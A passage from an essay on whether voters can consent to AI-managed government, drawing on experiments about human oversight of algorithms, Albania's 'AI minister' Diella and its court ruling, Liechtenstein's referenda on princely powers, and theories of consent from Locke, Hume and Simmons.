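In the three versions that mentioned a risk, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI. The sense of losing control rose even when people read only about benefits. In a pre-test with 301 other people, the benefits-only version also made readers more likely to agree that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. That claim was not in the vignette, so readers seem to have suspected dependency on their own.

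The experiment has some weaknesses. The added paragraphs describe failures as well as risks, and they use strong terms, such as the tax authority being "at the mercy of" its system. Some of the effect may therefore be a reaction to bad news about any public service. The experiment had no version in which the state depended just as heavily on a human contractor, which would have helped to separate that reaction from the effect of depending on AI. In the welfare vignettes alone, the fall in trust for dependency and contestability was too small to rule out chance. The panel wasn't a random sample of the public, and the study, dated May 2025, still appears to be a working paper.

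The experiment measures how people feel about invented descriptions, and people can feel in control when they aren't. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains hide longer-term risks. Citizens of the dependent country who had heard only about faster services might report more trust in government every year while their ministry lost its staff. Some citizens of the open country might feel powerless even though they could end the arrangement at the next vote.

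### A legal right that nobody can use

Parliament can revoke a delegation in law by passing a statute, but it can do so in practice only if the state can then do the work itself. Some invented figures for the dependent country illustrate how quickly a state can lose the practical ability to revoke a delegation while keeping the legal power.

The ministry has 2,000 budget officials when the system takes over. It dismisses none of them, but each year 15% of those remaining leave and the ministry does not replace them. It has 1,700 budget officials after one year and about 394 after ten.

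Now suppose that preparing a full budget takes at least 1,200 officials, and that a government determined to rebuild its staff could hire 250 a year while 15% of the staff still left each year.

| Years since the handover | Officials left | Years needed to get back to 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,228 | 0 |
| 5 | 887 | 4 |
| 7 | 641 | 5 |
| 8 | 545 | 6 |
| 10 | 394 | 7 |

If elections come every five years, a party that wins power seven years after the handover has just enough time to finish rebuilding before the next election, but a party that wins a year later does not. From then on, no government can complete the revocation it was elected to carry out within one term. It would have to seek re-election after imposing most of the burden and before delivering the benefit, and if it lost, its successor could stop the work.

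These figures are illustrative. A real ministry could shorten the delay by hiring abroad, bringing back retired officials or accepting a cruder budget for a few years. But the example assumes recruits are fully competent from their first day, although the universities have stopped training forecasters. If the ministry could add only 150 people a year, its staff would level off at 1,000 and never reach 1,200.

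Skills may also fade among those who stay. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people used an AI assistant for fraction problems or reading comprehension and then lost it without warning. Without it, they solved 57% of the problems on the fractions test, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Budgeting is very different from solving fractions, and a government would normally get some notice before losing its system. The same paper accepts that delegation can be harmless if the delegate is reliable and people need the skill it replaces only in limited circumstances. A budget system might seem to meet that standard for years, until an emergency in which the ministry badly needed the skill.

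A decision can be slow to reverse without being an abdication. Closing a country's nuclear power stations can take several parliaments, and few people would call that a loss of democratic control. A budget is different because nearly everything else a new government wants to do depends on it. Premise 3 of the endorsement argument, that the people can still withdraw their authorisation, should therefore mean that a government elected to end the arrangement could do so within its term. On that reading, the premise stops being true in the dependent country between the seventh and eighth years. Whether a people may give up the power permanently and on purpose is a separate constitutional question.

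### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Parliament would have less need to take back the whole budget if officials could catch individual mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green found that many policies let governments use algorithms if a human oversees the final decision, but that legislators had not thoroughly examined whether such oversight works. If it doesn't, he argues, these policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing anything. Oversight may also reassure people even if it doesn't work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, includes research suggesting that human involvement and routes of appeal could improve how citizens see government AI.

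Some of the experimental evidence supports Green. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study in which he and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. By this account, the score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number. The book adds that individual review tends to turn into rubber-stamping when there are many cases.

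Caseworkers may also trust software for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a support tool for caseworkers who officially have the final say. The paper describes how that safeguard could fail if a caseworker assumed that Avola simply applies the law and so overlooked an error, but it does not document cases of this happening.

Newer studies give less cause for concern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The rate of following wrong advice from an AI system was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The experiment didn't cover cases where people miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it, and such cases could matter a great deal for a budget.

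An official who readily rejects a system's advice may still be overseeing it badly. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 measures, 50 of them faulty, and an official who can't tell which ones are faulty rejects a tenth of all the measures at random. On average he stops five faulty measures and 95 sound ones. Parliament would see a hundred refusals and might conclude that the safeguard was working.

The best evidence for oversight comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers decided, with or without an algorithm's help, which reports of possible harm to investigate. Without it, they chose to investigate reports about Black children 20 percentage points more often than reports about other children. The algorithm's help reduced such disparities. Workers who had this help also produced smaller disparities than the algorithm would have produced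 alone, though that comparison relies on a calculation of what the algorithm would have decided. Similar differences in health outcomes were not statistically significant.

So people can improve on automated decisions, and the child protection result suggests that it helps if they know the work and judge one case at a time. Officials checking a budget would have to judge hundreds of connected measures, where a cut that looks sensible by itself could be a mistake when combined with others. They would also need skills that they have less reason to practise as the system improves.

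### Keeping a way back

Two of Tucker's rules for designing agencies are that the law should state explicitly any power politicians have to overrule an agency, and that the agency should have extensive contingency plans. The invented country already meets the first rule. Retained staff, practice runs, expiry dates and a second system could also help to keep revocation possible.

Retaining staff is the most important remedy, because the others either depend on it or achieve less. Keeping 1,200 officials at €80,000 each would cost €96 million a year, less than 0.05% of a €200 billion budget. Keeping them good at the job is harder. Ambitious people may not want to spend years writing budgets that never take effect, and a finance minister looking for savings will notice that nobody uses the officials' work. Parliament could give them a reason to stay by debating their alternative budget each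 year and adopting parts of it.

Practice runs would show whether the staff could still do the work. Once a year the ministry could write the real budget for one department without the system, choosing a different department each time. The department might get a slightly worse budget that year. A complete shadow budget would avoid that risk, but it would test only whether officials can draft a budget, not whether they can carry it out and deal with the consequences. Occasional runs at short notice would be more informative, because the ministry could hire consultants if it had a long warning.

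With an expiry date, such as the open country's, opponents don't have to build a majority for repeal. But expiry gives voters little choice if the government lacks the staff to take over. In the dependent country, a five-year limit would arrive when the ministry had 887 officials and needed four more years to rebuild. Voters would have to renew the system or go without a workable budget. The country would need to hold the vote at least four years before the authority ended, or keep enough officials that the ministry didn't need to rebuild.

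A second independent system, from a different supplier, would mainly make the AI's decisions easier to assess. Tucker wants committees to run agencies partly because a vote shows where experts disagree, and two systems given the same objective could also reveal disagreements. If each missed one serious fault in 20 and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in 400. But systems that share training data or methods would probably make many of the same mistakes, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models. A second system would also end the ministry's dependence on one supplier, though the ministry would still depend on AI.

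Keeping the choice open costs €96 million a year, which the country can easily afford if the system delivers even a small part of the higher incomes and longer lives promised in the referendum. A supporter might object that these precautions cancel the savings that made the handover attractive, but that objection would be serious only if the main purpose were to employ fewer officials.

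## What governments have handed to AI so far

No real government has become as reliant on AI as the dependent country, whose budget only a machine can write. Governments have given AI smaller jobs, such as sorting letters from the public and checking decrees. Their announcements do not always reflect how much they have handed over. In Albania, the prime minister promised that a piece of software would make every decision on public tenders, but a year later the Constitutional Court described it as an aid for processing data.

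### Albania's AI minister

Diella, built by Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. In September 2025, at the start of his fourth term, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement. He promised that AI would take all decisions on tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). Albania then ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index.

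Procurement is also a more reasonable job for software than setting a national budget. The buyer can state in advance what it wants and how it will score the bids, and choosing a printer supplier seldom involves the major value judgments that Tucker wants to leave to politicians. Bribery depends on officials having discretion, and a program that applied published criteria and recorded every score would leave them with less.

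The legal documents gave Diella much less than Rama had promised. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree that appointed Rama and made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of AI. The decree appointing the rest of the cabinet, three days later, repeated this. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama used his own speaking time for the avatar's first speech in parliament, because the decree had made Diella his responsibility. In its scripted speech, the avatar said it had been hurt by people calling it unconstitutional. Opposition deputies protested in the chamber.

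Albanians never voted on any of this. They re-elected Rama's Socialist Party in May 2025, four months before the decrees, and the government held no referendum afterwards. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha has sued, alleging that the government created the avatar from her face and voice without permission.

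### What Diella has decided

JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the government's own page on Diella. According to the page, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions as an assistant by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. The page describes Diella's mission as making services easier to reach, digitising the state's paperwork and bringing AI into important sectors, a description that doesn't include tenders.

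The sealed documents come closer to being decisions than anything else in these figures. But software that issues a certificate copying an entry from a public register makes no choice, because there is only one correct version of the certificate.

The best description of Diella's role in procurement comes from the Constitutional Court's judgment of October 2026, which treated it as an instrument that helps officials process tender data faster, with the aim of preventing unlawful acts. The court found that Diella cannot act independently. Neither the government's page nor the published summaries of the judgment mention any tender that Diella has decided. Rama's promise would have put the system at level three or four, but fourteen months later the evidence puts it at level one.

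That evidence is weak. The court ruled on Diella's legal status, relying largely on the decrees, and the summaries of its judgment don't describe any inspection of how procurement staff use the system. If staff routinely accept whichever bid it ranks first, Diella is already at level two. The government could settle this by publishing how often officials depart from the system's advice, and why.

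### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to strike down the two passages about Diella. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers because only the Assembly, Albania's parliament, can create a body of ministerial rank. The court took up the case in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October, which left the decrees in force.

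Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement. The judges considered three kinds of case that the constitution lets them hear, and decided that this was none of them:

1. They can review general rules. The decrees, however, addressed one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create new powers or structures.
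2. They can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the applicant must be a party to the dispute or directly harmed by it. The deputies were neither.
3. They can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. Diella, whatever the decrees call it, doesn't hold one.

Under the third ground, Diella isn't legally a minister, so the court never had to decide whether software may be one. The court explained why in its full judgment, published on 9 November. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes a passage in which the court calls the virtual minister an AI program without legal capacity or rights of its own, to which the rules on eligibility don't apply.

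Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they held a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but would have relied only on the first ground. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that this judge objected that the deputies had never raised the other two grounds, and warned that ruling on them could make it harder to bring later cases.

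The court therefore did not decide whether Diella's appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses. It is hard to see who could now get a ruling on that question. The deputies claimed that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and the Assembly, so those bodies would presumably have standing to complain. But Rama is the prime minister and leads the cabinet, and his party has a majority in the Assembly.

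However, the court limited how the government can use AI. It said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Officials keep the powers that the constitution and the law give them, and they remain responsible for whatever they do with AI. The court also listed conditions for using AI in public administration, including a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

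Read literally, this principle would stop a minister from quietly giving a system the power to award contracts. It probably wouldn't stop a constitutional amendment that did so openly, which is how a country might implement a referendum vote for AI-managed governance. It also can't do much about a gradual slide from level one to level two, because an official who signs whatever the system recommends still has the power in law, and a court would see only the signature.

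Albania also has yet to meet the court's conditions. Two civil society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the country's existing instruments offered technical guidance on AI but set no clear legal duties and provided no mechanism for oversight or for assessing effects on human rights. AKSHI put a draft AI law out for public consultation between 29 May and 26 June 2026 (*Modeli për dokumentin konsultativ*, 2026).

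### The investigation of the agency

In December 2025 a special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest, according to NOA's *Përfundon procesi për masat e AKSHI-t* (2025). The house arrest was a measure during a criminal investigation, not a sentence.

SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, is investigating high-value tenders run by AKSHI and alleges that a criminal group steered them towards favoured companies. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports allegations of unlawful selection criteria and of competitors being intimidated into withdrawing their appeals. Prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million. 24 Ore's *Agasi dhe Beqiraj, “kokat” e së njëjtës dosje të SPAK* reports that they accuse eight people, including officials and businessmen.

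By November 2026 Karçanaj no longer ran the agency and was under a court order to report regularly to the prosecutors, apparently in place of house arrest. Neither that report nor Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* mentions a trial or a verdict.

These are unproven allegations about people, and none of them involves rigging Diella. They are still useful for judging what a procurement system could prevent. If a ministry wants 400 laptops, an official who favours one company could add a requirement that only that company meets, such as having supplied three ministries in the past two years. Software that scores the bids correctly would then choose that company every time, even if nobody paid a bribe. It also could not detect that a losing bidder dropped an appeal because somebody had threatened him.

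A better system might flag criteria that only one company can meet, but the official responsible for acting on the warning could be the one who wrote the criteria. Whoever maintains the system could also change what it looks for. Citizens who trusted Diella to rid tenders of corruption would also have to trust the agency behind it, because a small group that controlled the agency could capture the system even if the software worked as designed.

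### Sorting, checking and drafting

Other governments have promised less. UK officials built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 submissions to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool doesn't recommend policy, and ministers decide how to respond to the themes it finds.

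Twenty-two hours for 50,000 submissions comes to about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. If they had taken a random sample and spent a minute on each submission, they would have read 1,320, or 2.6% of the total. If 50 people had written in about the same polluted well, and the tool had filed their letters under a general heading such as "water quality", there would be about a one in four chance that the sample contained none of those letters.

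Reading every submission by hand would take 2,500 hours at three minutes each, and tired readers miss things too. It would be sensible to spend some of the time saved on the submissions that were hardest for the tool to sort. But a consultation is one of the few ways for people to tell a government something it didn't ask about, and a minister who reads only a list of themes will see such points only if the tool's list includes them. Consult is at level one for policy but closer to level two for deciding which concerns reach the minister, because its sorting stands unless a checker notices a mistake.

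Ukraine has run a trial in which AI reviewed government decrees. This kind of review merely adds a second opinion as long as lawyers still read every decree. If they come to read only the decrees the AI flags, it in effect approves the rest. Leaving vacancies unfilled could be enough to bring that about, as in the dependent country. During a trial, people presumably still read everything, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the AI had missed anything.

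AI has also been used to draft legislation in Italy, Brazil and New Zealand. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that protected residents from paying for stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed after the vote that ChatGPT had written the text, which his colleagues had not known.

Whether that matters depends on what a vote on a law is for. Rosário's defenders can say that councillors vote on a text and should read it carefully whoever wrote it, and that lobbyists and junior staff have long drafted laws without anyone announcing it. But councillors decide how closely to read a text partly by who wrote it. They know which colleague is careless and which lobbyist has an interest in a particular clause, but they had no chance to apply what they knew about ChatGPT. The difference is slight for one ordinance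 about water meters, but it would be larger if a few models drafted most of a country's laws, because wording habits that nobody chose could then spread throughout them.

### The United Arab Emirates

The government of the United Arab Emirates, which has no electorate to consult, has announced a bigger role for AI than any of these tools has. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies.

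Based on these official statements, the system is at level one, the same as Diella, but the political position is very different. Albanian voters can remove the prime minister who is responsible for Diella. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's government, and citizens vote only for half the seats in an advisory council, if the rulers have put them on the list of voters. The Emirati system can't take away much democratic control because citizens have so little. Someone who judges governments by results might not mind, and the UAE may well find out sooner than most democracies whether AI improves its laws. If it does, that will be evidence of AI's competence, but it won't show whether a people can hand over such work and keep control of it, since the Emirati people never had that control.

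### Levels reached and voters asked

| Case | What the AI does | Level reached | Did voters approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, Diella | Assists citizens online; helps process tender data | One, though announced as three or four | No |
| UK, Consult | Sorts consultation replies into themes | One for policy, close to two for the sorting | No |
| Ukraine, decree review | Checks government decrees, in a trial | One, if lawyers still read every decree | No |
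| Italy, Brazil and New Zealand, drafting | Helps to write legislative texts | One | No |
| UAE, cabinet adviser | Advises ministers and federal boards, as announced | One | No electorate to ask |

None of these governments put its system to a vote, and it would be strange to expect one at level one. Elected governments ordinarily delegate work to tools they choose themselves, and they answer for the results at the next election. The argument for asking voters becomes stronger when officials stop checking the system's work, but a government may not notice when that happens.

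If Albania had held a referendum in September 2025 on whether an AI minister should decide all public tenders, and 62% had voted yes, those voters would have approved a system at level three or four. But if the court's description is accurate, they would have got a data-processing aid under the prime minister's control, and they would have had little means of discovering the difference themselves.

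## What an electorate's consent requires

Even with an honest count, the voters in that imagined Albanian referendum would have approved one arrangement and got another. Premise 2 of the endorsement argument is that a fair vote is free authorisation, so "fair" has to cover more than the counting. Consent is authorisation that people give freely, with adequate information and a real alternative. Endorsement is approval of an arrangement, whether or not those conditions are met. All five invented countries have endorsed their systems by 62%, but they may not all have consented.

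### From one patient to a whole electorate

A patient who agrees to a knee operation has consented if nobody threatened her, the surgeon explained the main risks, she was capable of weighing them, and she could have refused or chosen another treatment. If any of these conditions isn't met, her signature doesn't give the surgeon permission. All four conditions are harder to meet when a whole country is deciding.

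A secret ballot protects voters from many threats, because nobody can punish a voter without knowing how she voted. But it doesn't protect her from a penalty on her whole district, which the government uses in the forced case.

An electorate is also harder to inform than a patient. The patient can ask questions until she is satisfied, and she has good reason to, because it is her knee. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs pointed out that a voter has much less reason to study, because a single vote hardly ever decides a national result. People may also not notice what they don't know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey from the summer of 2026 that asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Among those who used AI every day, 82% said they understood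 the basics, but daily users as a group got 49% of the answers right, compared with 48% for all respondents.

Voters need to know what the system will maximise, who can change that objective, and how the country could go back to doing the work itself, but they don't need to know how the model works. The ballot paper in the invented referendum covers only the objective. After the vote, a supplier might also replace the model behind the budget every six months, and a patient who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to a different one. Holding a referendum on each update would be absurd. A reasonable rule is that the vote covers updates that leave the objective and parliament's power to overrule the system unchanged, but doesn't cover changes to either.

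A surgeon can judge whether a patient is capable of deciding, but anyone who judged voters this way would gain the power to exclude them. Southern American states, for example, used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. An electorate's competence therefore has to come from the conditions in which it decides, such as newspapers that investigate the plan, parties that disagree about it, and enough time to argue.

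Consent requires a real alternative. A patient who refuses treatment can go home, but a people can refuse an AI system only if the state can carry on without it. In the open case it can, because the ministry still drafts a full budget every year. If the dependent country voted again in year ten, a "no" vote would leave it without a workable budget.

One serious fault invalidates a patient's consent, but no electorate could meet that standard, because some of its millions of voters will always be frightened or misinformed. Courts face the same problem with ordinary elections, and they often ask whether the faults could have changed the result. In 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off because officials had mishandled 77,926 postal votes in a contest decided by 30,863 votes. The court found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the count.

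The same test works for the forced case. The yes side had 62%, so it would have lost if slightly more than 12 of those points came from people who would have voted no but were protecting their pensions. That is about one yes voter in five, which is easy to believe when people could lose their pensions. The government may still have had a genuine majority, but it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, because it created that doubt by threatening voters.

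### Hume's sleeping passenger

Some governments might prefer to skip the vote and say that people accept AI-managed governance by living with it. They could cite John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which distinguishes express consent, given by a definite promise or declaration, from tacit consent, given by enjoying anything within the government's territory. Locke counted owning land, lodging for a week and travelling on the highway as tacit consent. By this reasoning, a pensioner consents to an AI-run pension office when she fills in its form.

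David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant has no free choice to leave his country when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave it. Staying on the ship doesn't show that the man freely accepts the captain's authority. The pensioner is in much the same position, since she can avoid the system only by giving up her pension.

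Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but a very rare one. He still thought people had a duty to obey, because society needs order. A supporter of AI-managed governance could likewise argue that the system keeps the country running well. But this argument rests on results, and the supporter could no longer claim that the people had agreed.

The philosopher A. John Simmons is more sympathetic to tacit consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Suppose the chairman of a board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Their silence counts as consent because they know they are being asked to agree, have a clear period in which to object, and can object easily and with little harm to themselves. Simmons argues that merely living in a country doesn't meet these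 conditions.

If nobody has asked voters about the gradual spread of AI through their government, their silence doesn't meet even the first condition. In the dependent case, voters agreed to the budget system, but no one asked them whether the ministry should let its forecasters go. Their 62% approval of the system therefore doesn't extend to the dependence that followed.

Simmons also distinguishes approval, which is an attitude, from consent, which is an act that gives somebody a new right. People can approve of things that nobody has asked them about. A Frenchwoman may think highly of the Danish government without giving it any authority over her.

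### The 38% who voted no

Even when a vote meets every condition, many of the people it binds did not vote for the system. If the invented country has 10 million inhabitants, 7.5 million of them can vote, and turnout is 70%, then the 62% who voted yes are about 3.3 million people, or a third of those the system will govern. Another 2 million voted no. The rest were too young, had no right to vote or stayed at home. In time the system will also govern people who weren't born at the time of the vote.

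Locke argued that the minority is bound because everyone who joins a political society agrees, by joining, to accept what the majority decides, since a single body can move only one way. But few people have ever joined a state in this sense, and Locke himself denied that a father could bind his children by his own agreement. He therefore relied on tacit consent for most people, which is open to Hume's objection that a passenger doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

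A better reply is that democratic authorisation has never required unanimity. People who voted against an income tax still have to pay it. Waiting for everyone to agree would also favour the existing arrangement, such as a finance ministry, which never had unanimous consent either.

This reply works, but it changes the premise. The 38% did not consent. They have a reason to accept the result because they had an equal say in it and can try to win next time. "The people consented" is shorthand for this, and it is harmless as long as there is a next time. A child who is eight on the day of the referendum will be able to vote ten years later. In the open country, she can then help decide whether to renew the system. She can vote against it in the dependent country too, but the ministry there will have nobody left to do the work.

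### Threats, warnings and rivals

Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to make people worse off if they refuse. Many choices are unpleasant without being coerced. A patient with gangrene may have to choose between losing a leg and dying, but the surgeon who offers to amputate doesn't coerce her, and her consent is valid.

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compared what a proposal would do to someone with what would otherwise have happened to them. A threat makes refusal worse than this baseline, while an offer makes acceptance better. Much of the later argument has been about how to set the baseline, and one common answer is what people have a right to. Pensioners in the forced case have a right to their pensions, so the government is threatening them. If it had instead said, truthfully, that the pension fund would run out in eight years without the savings the system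 was likely to make, it would have been giving a warning. The warning might frighten the same people into the same vote, but the government would not be causing the loss it described. Since any government that made a threat would prefer to call it a warning, voters would need an independent body, such as an audit office, to check the figures.

Pressure from rivals is harder to classify. Two more invented countries, Denby and Esker, would both rather keep human budgeting. But an AI system would bring faster growth, and the country without one would lose investment to its neighbour. The figures show how well off each electorate would consider itself, out of ten.

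| | Denby | Esker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts the system | 7 | 7 |
| Only Denby adopts it | 8 | 4 |
| Only Esker adopts it | 4 | 8 |
| Both adopt it | 5 | 5 |

Esker and Denby face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's voters are better off adopting the system whatever the other country does, so both countries vote yes and end up at five when they could have stayed at seven.

Denby has a right to choose its own way of governing and has threatened nobody, so it has not coerced Esker. Esker may still not have chosen freely. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it only because every alternative is unacceptable. In one of her examples, a woman may leave her city but stays because the desert around it would kill her. Whether Esker is in that position depends on how bad its four out of ten is. If it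 means somewhat slower growth, Esker has an acceptable alternative, as countries do now when they decline to match a neighbour's low taxes. If it means Esker could no longer defend itself, the voters had very little choice.

An electorate that votes under competitive pressure to be governed by AI could still authorise the system. A man who jumps into a taxi to escape a mugger owes the driver the fare, unless the driver hired the mugger. By the same reasoning, the pressure doesn't invalidate the vote unless the people who gain from the handover created it or lied about its size.

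But Esker's voters have authorised less than the voters in the open case did. They accepted the system as a response to Denby's, so if Denby gives its system up, Esker's voters should decide again whether to keep theirs. Both electorates would have preferred a treaty under which neither country adopted AI budgeting, but neither could secure one through its own vote. A ballot in one country can therefore be fair and still leave out the option that most voters want.

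### Liechtenstein and its prince

The voters of Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people, have twice decided how much power their unelected prince should have. Under the constitution of 1921, the people and the prince share power, and every law needs the prince's signature, including laws passed by referendum. According to the political scientist Wilfried Marxer's *Monarchy and Direct Democracy in Liechtenstein* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2021), a prince has refused to sign only once, over a hunting law in 1961.

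In August 2002, after a ten-year dispute with elected politicians, Prince Hans-Adam II and his son Alois registered a popular initiative to change the constitution. A citizens' group registered a rival initiative that October, according to the official voter information in abstimmungen.li's *Volksabstimmung vom 14./16. März 2003*. The prince said he would leave the country if he lost and would not sign the rival proposal if it won.

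The prince of Liechtenstein's proposed constitutional reform got 64.3% of the vote in March 2003, and the rival proposal got 16.6%, on a turnout of 87.7%. RFE/RL (2003) counted the rights to dismiss the government, nominate judges and rule by emergency decree among his gains. The Princely House of Liechtenstein's *The Liechtenstein Constitution* presents the change to emergency decrees as a restriction, because it limits their duration and content. The reform also gave voters the right to abolish the monarchy by referendum, which the prince cannot veto.

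In 2011 Alois, by then running the country for his father, said he would veto a proposal to legalise abortion, and it failed with 47.7%. Campaigners responded with an initiative to end the veto over referendum results. In July 2012, 76.4% voted against it. (Fox News' *Liechtenstein rejects call to remove prince's veto* gives 76.1%, the government's figure on the day.)

Veenendaal (2017), in *The curious case of Liechtenstein*, asks whether a country is a democracy if most of its voters willingly give important powers to an unelected ruler. Whether Liechtenstein's voters did so willingly in 2003 depends on the four conditions, and the vote met some of these more fully than others.

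Voters had plenty of information. The campaign lasted for months and included many public meetings. In December 2002 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution of Liechtenstein*. Marxer notes that the commission had concerns about the prince's strong powers. But in an interview published by the Liechtenstein-Institut, a research institute, the interviewee says that the provisions did not decisively influence the result and that most people had made up their minds long before. The prince's side apparently focused on the danger that he would leave.

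The prince had every right to live in Vienna, and his family had lived in Vaduz for only 70 of its 300 years in power, according to The Independent's *Liechtenstein voters make prince Europe's most powerful ruler*. Voters had no right to keep him, so he was stating his terms for staying in the job rather than threatening them. His announcement that he would not sign the rival proposal is more troubling, because he was using a public power to make one of the options on the ballot worthless. Voters could still reject both proposals and keep the old constitution, but it also contained the veto, so they could not get rid of the veto without his agreement.

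That helps to explain an odd survey result from the dispute, which the Liechtenstein-Institut also published. Nearly two thirds of respondents said that nobody, including the prince, should be able to block laws that parliament had passed. Only about a quarter sympathized with his wish to move to Vienna if he couldn't play a bigger part in politics. Some of these people may have changed their minds before the vote. Others probably voted for the prince despite disliking his veto, because he wouldn't accept any option that removed it.

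Opponents of the prince also faced intimidation. The Independent reports that some found mutilated animals on their doorsteps, though its account does not connect him to this. Veenendaal describes a close-knit society in which people who criticise the prince face social exclusion. A secret ballot protects these critics when they vote, but not when they try to persuade their neighbours beforehand.

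The result in 2012 is better evidence of consent. The family could have vetoed this initiative as well, but voters now had a way to remove the prince altogether if he ignored them. In a survey reported by the Liechtenstein-Institut, trust in the princely house was the main reason for voting no, although many people also feared that the monarchy would gradually disappear. The margin was also wider in 2012. To change the result, fear would have had to account for more than a third of the no votes, compared with more than 22% of the prince's votes in 2003.

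Wolf (2025), in *European microstates and political legitimacy beyond liberal-democratic constitutionalism*, disputes the claim that Liechtenstein is among the least democratic states in Western Europe, and argues that Europe's microstates have democratic features that several larger countries lack. Liechtenstein's voters have the right to abolish their monarchy, which supports his argument, since British voters have no such right. But people who like the prince and dislike one of his vetoes are unlikely to abolish the monarchy over it, so he can ignore them on many single questions before they would consider abolishing it. Voters who could scrap their country's budget system but not correct a single budget would have the same problem.

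A company that supplied a budget system could do what the prince did. Before a renewal vote, it might announce that it would withdraw its software unless voters gave the system more authority. It would have the right to withdraw once its contract ended. Voters in the open country could accept the loss, because their officials can still write a budget. In the dependent country, where officials no longer can, the announcement would be close to a threat, even though it was lawful.

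### What people say they want

No electorate has voted on AI-managed governance, so the closest evidence comes from opinion surveys, which seem to contradict each other. In late 2025, 41% of young American voters supported giving an AI system control of most public policy. In a 2026 survey of people in 69 countries, 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions.

The American figure comes from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The survey, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The proposal would have lost, with 41% in favour, 49% opposed and 10% unsure.

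Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that interviewers first told people that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. They then asked whether, supposing AI continued to improve, people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving it to "an advanced AI system". This wording favours a yes because it mentions problems with the present arrangement but not what could go wrong with the new one. The sponsor opposes the idea, but a high figure also suited the argument of Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre responsible and called the results stunning and the trend "incredibly dangerous".

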